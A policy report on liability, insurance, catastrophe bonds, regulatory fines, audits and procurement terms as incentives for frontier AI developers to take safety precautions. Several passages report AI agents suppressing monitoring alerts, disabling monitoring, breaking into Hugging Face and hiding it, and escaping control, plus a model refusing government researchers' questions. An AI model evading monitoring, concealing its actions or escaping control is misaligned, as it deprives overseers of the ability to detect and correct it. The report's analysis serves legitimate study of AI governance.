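Before covering an AI system, insurers often run simulations to see how frequently it makes mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its policy to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Munich Re charges according to how much customers use a model, caps its payout under each guarantee, and requires regular reports so that it can spot a cluster of failures early.

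Simulations reveal common errors much better than rare ones. If a model makes no serious error in 10,000 independent test tasks, a tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million similar tasks a day would still produce about 300 serious errors. No practical number of simulated tasks could directly establish that a disaster is as unlikely as one in a billion, so an insurer would have to inspect the developer itself.

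Because policy limits are small, insurers also have little reason to investigate that closely. In the running example, the $50 million precaution would reduce expected claims on a $50 million policy by only $500,000, so an insurer would lose money if it spent more than that on inspections or discounts to obtain the precaution. On OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover, the reduction would be $3 million.

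Brokers and insurers told the Wall Street Journal that insurance could make developers safer by imposing conditions, but the story gives no example of a developer changing its conduct to get cover or a lower premium. The effect on frontier developers is therefore plausible but unproven. A developer as rich as Anthropic could also reject an insurer's conditions and carry the risk itself.

Insurers may have more influence through deployers. LawAI, a research institute, gives the example of an insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. The insurer gains more from fireproofing one house than the owner does, because the neighbours are safer too. An insurer with thousands of customers using the same model would likewise gain if that model were safer. It could charge less to businesses that chose safer models, and developers would then have to compete on safety to win those customers.

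Executives might also respond to a threat to their own insurance. Directors' and officers' policies protect them from personal liability, but David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to pay because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That could push executives to fix known problems, but it could equally make them reluctant to let anyone write the problems down.

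### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that developers turn to investors instead of insurers. Under a *catastrophe bond*, investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly sum. If a defined catastrophe happens, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. Reinsurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Because the money is set aside beforehand, victims do not depend on anyone's ability to pay after the disaster.

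The yearly payment has to exceed the expected loss by a wide margin, because investors dislike risks that nobody understands. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand an additional four to six times that amount. The payment would then be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the money invested. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think regulation and experience could raise this to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

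Reti and Weil would reward care by tying each developer's payment to an independent index of its safety practices. Suppose the $2 billion developer in the running example had to issue a $500 million bond, and investors charged the expected loss plus five times that amount. Without the precaution, the developer would pay 12%, or $60 million a year. If the precaution halved the risk, the index reflected this, and investors kept the same multiple, the payment would fall to $30 million. The developer would also save $20 million on the expected loss of its own assets. Together, these savings would just cover the precaution's $50 million cost. Investors' dislike of the risk increases the reward for reducing it, but also makes the bond so expensive that a developer with little to lose would not issue one voluntarily.

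Much depends on the trigger, the event that releases the money. Payment could wait until a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. It could follow automatically from a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. This is faster, but it might release money when there was little harm, or fail to release it when there was. Payment could also depend on total AI losses across the industry. Nobody would have to decide which developer was responsible, but a careless developer would share the cost with careful ones. Reti and Weil suggest a combination in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court ruling later releases it.

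Leung and colleagues think catastrophe bonds for AI do not yet exist because nobody has agreed on a measurable trigger. Investors might also lose money on the bonds just as their technology shares fell, which is less of a problem with earthquake bonds. Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk would seem to be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But the lack of buyers might only mean that investors distrusted the index or the trigger.

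### A government backstop

Some industry officials want the government to pay for the largest AI losses. The federal government already shares insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks. It can borrow far more than any insurer, so it could cover a correlated loss that would bankrupt the private market. Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements and rank a government backstop as the one with the most moral hazard. They also expect it to appear last, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to create one. They expect contracts between companies and the use of backup models to come first, followed by mutual insurers.

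A free government backstop would most weaken the incentives of developers rich enough to pay for the harm they cause. If the government covered everything above the first $1 billion, a developer able to pay the whole $10 billion in the running example would save $10 million in expected payments by taking the precaution, instead of $100 million, and would not take it. If the developer had to bear half of the loss above $1 billion, it would save $55 million, just enough to justify the precaution. The government could instead charge premiums based on risk, as Trout suggests, if officials could estimate the risk.

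### When victims can insure more cheaply

Proposals to expand developers' liability often assume that insurance will pay the victims. Many legal scholars favour strict liability for AI because claimants will struggle to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. He reasons that many victims already have health insurance or other cover of their own. If a developer's liability insurer also pays for their injuries, customers have to fund both kinds of insurance, one of them through higher product prices.

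Suppose each user of a medical chatbot faces $100 a year in expected injury costs, which her health insurance covers, and she can never prove negligence. Strict liability makes the developer more careful, which cuts those costs to $80 and saves her $20. But the developer now needs liability insurance for the remaining $80. If legal expenses equal payouts, this insurance adds $160 a year to the price of the product. The user gets back $80 of that on average, as compensation or through lower health premiums. Even after the $20 saving, she is $60 a year worse off, although the product is safer.

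The result depends on how much safer strict liability makes the product and how much it costs to administer. If legal expenses were only $10, she would be $10 better off.

Geistfeld's argument is strongest for ordinary injuries to customers, who pay for the developer's liability through the price. It is weaker for risks to third parties. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the developer, so it benefits from the developer's liability without paying for it. Victims also may not be able to insure against a catastrophe more cheaply than the developer can, because if one fault injured millions of people or shut down thousands of businesses, their insurers would face all the claims at once.

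## Fines and compulsory audits in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

A regulator can fine a developer before its model has hurt anyone, and no victim has to prove a loss. The legislature sets the maximum fine, which may be far more or far less than the potential harm. The money normally goes to the state, so a fine does not compensate people whom the model later injures. But the developer can still pay a fine imposed before a catastrophe, whereas damages afterwards may bankrupt it.

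Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that let the state fine frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other businesses build into their products.

### Who faces fines, and for what

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to companies that train, or start to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties, and nearly all the fines, apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

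The Californian statute, reproduced in AGORA's public database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evades control.

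New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) impose similar duties. *Article 101* of the EU AI Act sets out the fines for general-purpose models. They apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

| Law | What can lead to a fine | Maximum | Who enforces it | From when |
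|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, plus failing to register | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register | Attorney general; a state financial regulator for registration | 1 January 2027 |
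| Illinois SB 315 | The same as New York, plus skipping the annual audit | The same as New York | Attorney general; the state emergency agency for registration | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the rules for models, withholding information or access, ignoring an order | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

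Only the EU law punishes unsafe conduct directly. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that every provider must meet documentation and copyright requirements, while providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Commission could therefore fine a company that negligently left a serious risk in place, even if its documents were complete and honest. Models on the market before August 2025 have a longer transition period.

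The state laws punish unsafe conduct only if it breaks a promise in the developer's own framework. If a developer promises to run dangerous tests on computers with no internet connection and then connects them, the attorney general can seek a penalty. A competitor that runs the same test on connected computers but promised only "appropriate isolation" may owe nothing. Developers therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks. If they later make an important change, such as weakening a promise, they have to publish it with a justification within 30 days.

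### What a fine is worth to a developer

A fine makes the $50 million precaution worthwhile if

(reduction in the chance of a fine) × (size of the fine) ≥ $50 million

leaving aside any damages the developer might owe. Suppose the developer has an annual turnover of $65 billion. (The figure is illustrative. Article 101 uses turnover in the previous financial year, which for a fast-growing company can be much lower than its current rate of sales.) The maximum EU fine is 3% of that, or $1.95 billion. The precaution pays for itself if it lowers the chance of this fine by about 2.6 percentage points.

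In California, where the maximum fine is $1 million, preventing one violation would save at most $1 million, which is less than the precaution costs. To pay for itself, the precaution would have to prevent 50 violations that were each certain to draw the maximum fine. In New York or Illinois it would have to prevent 18, because the maximum fine rises to $3 million after the first violation.

The maximum penalty therefore depends heavily on how courts count violations. If 80 of the losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California had each violated its framework, the maximum under SB 53 would be $80 million. A $50 million precaution that prevented at least 50 of them could then be worth buying.

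Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Under the original maximums, preventing three fines that were otherwise certain would have been enough to justify the precaution.

The EU maximum may also overstate what a developer would pay. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the EU's code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the fine were $195 million, a tenth of the maximum, the precaution would have to lower the probability of a fine by about 26 percentage points.

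Experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines may be infrequent. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission has supervised large platforms under it since April 2023 and has made 20 preliminary findings of a breach. It has fined three companies, between €120 million and €550 million each. Several cases are still open, and others ended when the company agreed to change its service, which may have been better for users than a fine.

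A large fine can also make a developer spend too much on safety. Suppose a precaution prevents $100 million of expected harm and lowers the chance of a $1.95 billion fine by 15 percentage points. The developer would pay up to $292.5 million for it, nearly three times its value to society. Damages equal to the harm avoid this problem.

The Commission's power over sales may worry a rich developer more than a fine. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) notes that the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it or order a recall in extreme cases. If the developer with $65 billion in turnover made a fifth of its sales in the EU, a one-month suspension there would cost it about $1.1 billion in revenue.

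### What an audit adds

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the usual approach, in which regulators depend on documents the developers write about themselves. The auditor can see unredacted versions of those documents and whatever else is reasonably necessary. The auditor's report must describe any important departures from the requirements and assess whether the staff responsible for safety have real authority. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

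An audit makes it more likely that someone will discover a breach. Suppose that skipping the precaution would violate the developer's framework, and that an audit raises the chance of detection and punishment from 2% to 10%. With a fine of $1.95 billion, the expected penalty rises from $39 million to $195 million, so the developer takes the precaution. With a fine of $3 million, it rises only from $60,000 to $300,000, and the developer still skips the precaution. Illinois's audits therefore add little deterrence, because its fines are too small.

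The audit may have more effect through the courts. SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights intact. In a negligence case, a report showing that the developer knew it was ignoring its own safety procedure would be valuable evidence of breach. Suppose the developer in the running example could pay the whole $10 billion, and that such a report would raise the claimants' chance of winning from 20% to 30%. The developer's expected liability without the precaution would rise from $40 million to $60 million. It would then take the precaution, since a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing under negligence. A clean audit would help the developer defend itself, and some legislators would go further and shield compliant companies from lawsuits.

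This depends on how candid the auditor is. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. SB 315 forbids payment that depends on the result and bars either company from having a financial interest in the other. But an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to avoid offending its client, and the law does not require developers to change auditors. A state could reduce the conflict by choosing the auditor itself and charging developers for the audit, much as Illinois will charge them for administering the law.

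Developers may also have few auditors to choose from. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence from the developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that delaying the audit requirement until 2028 gives the field time to build this expertise. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not require them.

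An audit checks compliance with the law, so a developer with a weak framework can pass even if the auditor is capable and independent. To protect secrets or security, the developer is also allowed to stop the auditor from taking notes or copying documents. Some breaches may leave no reliable record. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor who relied on the resulting logs might conclude that nothing had happened.

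Employees can reveal some of what an audit misses. All three states protect safety staff at frontier developers who report serious dangers or violations, though to differing degrees. In California, a large developer must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. California has been able to seek penalties under SB 53 since January, but none appears to have become public by early December.

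California's November suit over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents reportedly alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither claim depends on SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable "critical safety incident". Such an incident must generally involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has actually happened. There is an exception for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

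The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done, so the state could argue that the exception applies. OpenAI could reply that the risk of a catastrophe did not increase enough. Many of the other incidents may not have been reportable under SB 53. The state might have a better argument if OpenAI misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 also forbids. The maximum penalty for that is $1 million per violation, compared with the $2,500 the state is seeking under the unfair competition law.

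Violations have been difficult to detect. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. To improve its own expertise, the attorney general's office was planning in November 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

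Before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about the Mythos model without getting access to it, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May 2026. OpenAI had offered access to one of its models. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access. It can also evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), and is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself.

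The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring, and the other covered copyright and training data (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about 10 companies received the first set and about 20 the second (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*), though Mondaq puts the second group at more than 30. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

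These requests do not mean the Commission has found a breach. It was still reviewing the replies in October, and it does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model by early December. The Commission can test a model itself if a reply is inadequate, and it can fine a company for giving misleading information. For now, the fines can affect developers only through what they expect the Commission to do.

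### Paperwork, new entrants and outdated standards

Under the state laws, a developer can avoid every fine by publishing a modest framework, following it and describing it honestly, while taking risks that the framework does not address. Honest documents are still useful when no fine follows, because an insurer can use them to set a premium and a court can compare them with what other developers do. This is a good argument for requiring the documents, but it does not show that the fines themselves make developers safer. For the fines to do that, the states would need to penalize developers for leaving serious risks in place, as the EU does, or set minimum standards for the frameworks.

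Fines and compliance costs could also discourage new companies from competing with OpenAI or Anthropic. The states have largely avoided this by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from the framework and audit requirements. The main penalties do not apply to these developers either, even if they fail to report an incident. The EU rules could be harsher on small companies, because the €15 million maximum fine applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million. That is 30% of annual sales for a company with a turnover of €50 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

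The fines exempt small developers, which are the least likely to be able to pay damages. The problem may grow as powerful computing becomes cheaper. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the 10²⁶ threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might eventually pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover these developers sooner, but it would also reduce competition somewhat.

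Detailed rules can also become outdated, and a developer that fears a fine may keep using an approved test after someone has invented a better one. The state laws make this unlikely because developers write their own frameworks and must review them every year. California will also review its definitions annually. The risk is greater in the EU, where the Commission has sent companies guidance on how outside experts should evaluate their models. A developer might follow that guidance even when its engineers know of a better method, because fines can reach 3% of turnover. The Commission could prevent this by accepting any test that a developer can show is at least as good, but it would need enough expertise to judge the evidence.

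## Government purchasing conditions as a safety incentive

A government that buys AI can refuse to pay for a model unless its developer has taken specified precautions. This incentive does not depend on an accident or a lawsuit. The developer weighs the cost of the precautions against the profit it would lose without the contract and any damage to its reputation from being turned away.

Suppose a federal agency offers a $200 million contract, open only to developers that have taken the $50 million precaution in the running example. At a 30% profit margin, the contract is worth $60 million to a developer, which is more than the precaution costs, so the developer takes the precaution. At a 20% margin, the contract is worth only $40 million, so the developer turns it down.

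Other incentives can make up the difference. Under strict liability, the precaution already saves the $2 billion developer $20 million in expected damages, so even at the lower margin the developer would gain $60 million in total and comply. A second buyer with the same condition would also help, because the developer pays for the precaution only once. Competition for the contract weakens the incentive. If the developer must take the precaution before bidding and has an even chance of winning, a $60 million profit has an expected value of only $30 million.

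### What federal agencies ask for

In 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on buying AI. The first, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to test AI systems before choosing one, as far as practicable. Contracts must also let agencies keep testing with data the vendor has not seen. Extra risk controls apply to "high-impact" uses, such as decisions that affect someone's health, housing or civil rights.

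The second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), carries out President Trump's order against "woke" AI. It requires large language models to be truthful and politically neutral. Vendors must supply their acceptable use rules and a summary document, such as a model card, which often lists known risks and test scores. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued mandatory guidance to its contracting officers, including those who buy for the nuclear weapons programme.

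The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, put its own clause into effect on 19 October 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated tests of a model's safety and suspend its use at any time. The vendor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the model must also include commercially reasonable means of human oversight and intervention for agencies.

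Only some of these terms concern safety.

| Subject | First OMB memorandum | Second OMB memorandum | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Testing before and after purchase; controls on high-impact uses | Summary document, often listing known risks | Government safety tests; notice of weaker guardrails; human oversight |
| Cost and competition | Clear prices; protection against dependence on one vendor | None | Data export in standard formats |
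| Data rights | No training of commercial models on non-public government data without consent | None | Similar limits on training; deletion when the contract ends |
| Accuracy and neutrality | None specific to political content | Truthful, politically neutral answers | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |

GSA softened its neutrality requirement after objections from industry. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the June draft would have required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool", while the final version calls for reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity.

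The safety terms mainly protect the agency and the people affected by its decisions. They do not limit the risk that a developer's models create for everyone else. A vendor that weakens its guardrails must report the change, but the clause does not automatically forbid it. None of the terms would clearly require the $50 million precaution, so a developer could win the contract without paying for it. To change that, an agency would have to specify the precaution or a result that only a careful developer could achieve.

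### Cybersecurity certification and false claims

The Department of Defense has more experience using contracts to make suppliers safer. Since the end of 2017 it has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 cybersecurity requirements. For years most of them assessed their own compliance, and in 2019 the Department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently applying the required protections.

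The Department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it began adding to contracts in November 2025. Contractors with less sensitive information can still assess themselves, but many others will need an independent assessment every three years. The Department planned to start requiring these assessments widely in November 2026. A senior official at each company must also confirm every year that the company still complies.

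A company that confirms it meets the government's purchasing conditions exposes itself to the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A contractor can break this law with an ordinary invoice if it misrepresents its compliance with a requirement that matters to the government's decision to pay. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot protect itself by declining to check. Insiders such as employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, which makes concealment riskier.

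In March 2025 the Department of Justice announced that the defence contractor MORSECORP had settled one such case for $4.6 million. In 2021 the company had given itself a cybersecurity score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. The settlement did not depend on anyone having stolen information from MORSECORP.

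The same law could apply to an AI developer that falsely claimed to have taken a required precaution. Suppose the developer in the example collected the $200 million without spending the $50 million. If a court treated the whole price as the government's loss, the developer would owe $600 million, and lying would be unprofitable if the chance of getting caught were above about 8%. But if the model worked well and the court put the loss at $10 million, the developer would owe only $30 million. That is less than it saved, so it would gain from lying even if it were certain to be caught, leaving aside the penalties for each claim and the loss of future contracts.

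OMB's second memorandum may make such cases easier to bring. It tells agencies to identify their requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to fix a breach. That wording would also help to show that a false statement was material under the False Claims Act, but the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that labelling a requirement as a condition of payment is not enough to prove this. If agencies routinely paid vendors they knew to be in breach, a court could conclude that the requirement was not material.

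AI purchasing still resembles defence cybersecurity in its earlier stage, when contractors assessed themselves. A commentary in Lawfare criticises the second memorandum for letting vendors evaluate their own performance and for treating existing contracts leniently. Agencies can test a model's ordinary behaviour themselves rather than rely on a vendor's score. But unlike cybersecurity, with its 110 requirements, catastrophe prevention has no agreed list, and a vague promise of "appropriate safeguards" is hard to prove false.

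### Small contracts, separate models and few suppliers

In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. $200 million is about 0.3% of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic had reportedly reached a year later. A contract that is a small share of revenue can still pay for a precaution with a fixed cost. For example, a $60 million profit on the contract would cover $50 million of testing, however much the developer earns elsewhere.

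The contract's small share of the developer's revenue matters when a condition affects its other sales. If stricter safeguards on every product reduced a developer's $65 billion in annual sales by 1%, the developer would lose $650 million a year, more than three times the value of the whole contract. Government purchasing is therefore better suited to paying for tests and security than to paying for delayed releases or restrictions on popular products.

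A developer may also limit its precautions to the model it sells to the government. Anthropic, for example, has a separate government version called ClaudeGov. If the $10 billion harm in the running example would come from a criminal using the commercial version, extra safeguards on the government version would leave the risk at 2%. Conditions on how the developer tests its underlying models or protects them from theft would apply to both versions. Unlike terms about the delivered product, they could also cover internal testing, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

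Agencies can enforce these conditions only if they can manage without a supplier that breaks them. If only a few companies make models good enough for a task, and none accepts a condition, the agency has to drop the condition or go without a model. OMB's rules against dependence on one vendor could therefore improve safety, although their main purpose is to save money. GSA's clause also makes a vendor liable for some of the cost of removing its model if the government ends the contract because of a breach. The vendor pays up to 25% of the order's value, or $50 million on a $200 million order, and the agency pays anything above that.

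### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Purchasing conditions can also make AI less safe if the buyer wants fewer restrictions. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

On 26 February, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a statement that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the Department had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. In what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026)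 calls a "very public breakup", the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to give way.

On 3 March Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This ended Anthropic's sales to the Department, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government could also prohibit its contractors and their suppliers from using Anthropic's products.

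Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of them was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the different results partly to the wording of the two laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate or disrupt a system. The majority concluded that the Department had acted because Anthropic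 rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

The Department of War argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports two incidents that the Department cited. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had taken the view that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov after deployment. The D.C. Circuit majority still found the Department's concern reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

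By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling. The California injunction remained in force, but the other designation did too, so the Department could still tell contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their Department work.

Both sides have a serious argument about safety. An elected government arguably has a better claim than a private company to decide which lawful military operations should go ahead, and a model that stops working at the wrong moment could lead to deaths. But an unreliable model that chooses targets could kill people too, including bystanders who have no say in the contract. Neither ruling settles which danger is greater, since that depends on how the military would use the model and how well it works.

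A buyer can reward a developer for removing a restriction that does protect outsiders. Suppose the restriction costs nothing to keep and cuts the chance of the $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%, and a buyer offers a contract worth $60 million in profit if the developer removes it. Under strict liability, a developer able to pay for the whole harm would refuse, because removing the restriction would add $100 million to its expected damages. The developer that can pay at most $2 billion would accept, because its expected damages would rise by only $20 million.

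Other agencies could have made similar demands under GSA's first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have let the government use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and stopped the model from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. It would also have required vendors to report any weakening of their guardrails, which suggests that GSA valued some restrictions but objected to others. GSA has replaced that draft, but *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that the final clause still overrides any conflicting terms of service.

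Anthropic was rich enough to resist, and its record share offering went ahead in November while one of the designations was still in force. A small developer that depended on federal contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

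## Illinois Senate Bill 3444 and other proposals to change developers' liability

Legislators can change a developer's incentives by changing when people it harms may sue. Senator Bill Cunningham filed Illinois Senate Bill 3444 (SB 3444) in February 2026. The bill would have barred many suits over the largest AI disasters if the developer had published safety documents and had not been reckless. OpenAI supported the bill, then disavowed its main provision. Other proposals would make developers easier to sue.

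### What SB 3444 would have protected

SB 3444, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, concerns "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also either involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or result from the model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

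The second requirement makes the shield narrower than some news reports suggested. If a criminal personally directed a model to break into hospitals' computers, the hospitals could still sue the developer under ordinary law. If agents broke in on their own, as they did at Hugging Face, the shield could apply once the damage reached $1 billion.

The bill covers models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. It sets no minimum revenue, so it would also protect a small developer that could never pay for a disaster. It does not protect deployers, whom victims could still sue.

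To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on its tests at release. The protocol must summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what it does to reduce them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and "whether and how" it uses outside assessors. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a developer could apparently meet the last requirement by saying it uses no outside assessors. It could also redact trade secrets.

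A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The bill would not require the developer to fix a serious danger found in federal testing.

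### The effect on the $50 million precaution

Suppose the $10 billion harm in the running example is a critical harm, and the developer could pay for all of it. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that skips the $50 million precaution faces a 2% chance of owing $10 billion, or $200 million on average. Under SB 3444, a developer that had published its documents and was merely careless would owe nothing. Taking the precaution would not reduce the damages it owed, so its collectable share would be zero even though it could pay in full.

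The exception for recklessness preserves some incentive to take precautions. A person is reckless, roughly, if she knows of a serious risk and unjustifiably ignores it. If there were a 20% chance that a court would find it reckless to skip the precaution, the developer's expected liability would be $40 million, and it would still skip the precaution. It would take the precaution only if the chance were at least 25%. Because recklessness depends on what the developer knew, the exception also gives it a reason not to investigate a danger too closely.

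A developer would lose its shield from liability if it promised a precaution in its protocol and then released the model without it. It would therefore be legally safest leaving expensive precautions out of the protocol. And since the developer has to follow the protocol only before release, it could neglect the monitoring it had promised afterwards and keep the shield, unless a court found the neglect reckless.

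The $1 billion threshold creates another odd incentive. A careless developer whose model caused $900 million of property damage could owe all of it, but if the damage grew to $1.1 billion, it might owe nothing. A developer that deliberately let an incident grow would presumably lose the liability shield, but one that was slow to contain it might benefit from the delay.

### OpenAI's support and the end of the bill

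In April 2026 OpenAI backed SB 3444, while Anthropic opposed it and supported a rival bill, SB 3261. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quotes Anthropic's objection that a transparency law should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use AI.

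Lior, the Drexel law professor, told Munis that a company's state of mind does not usually matter legally when it engages in highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

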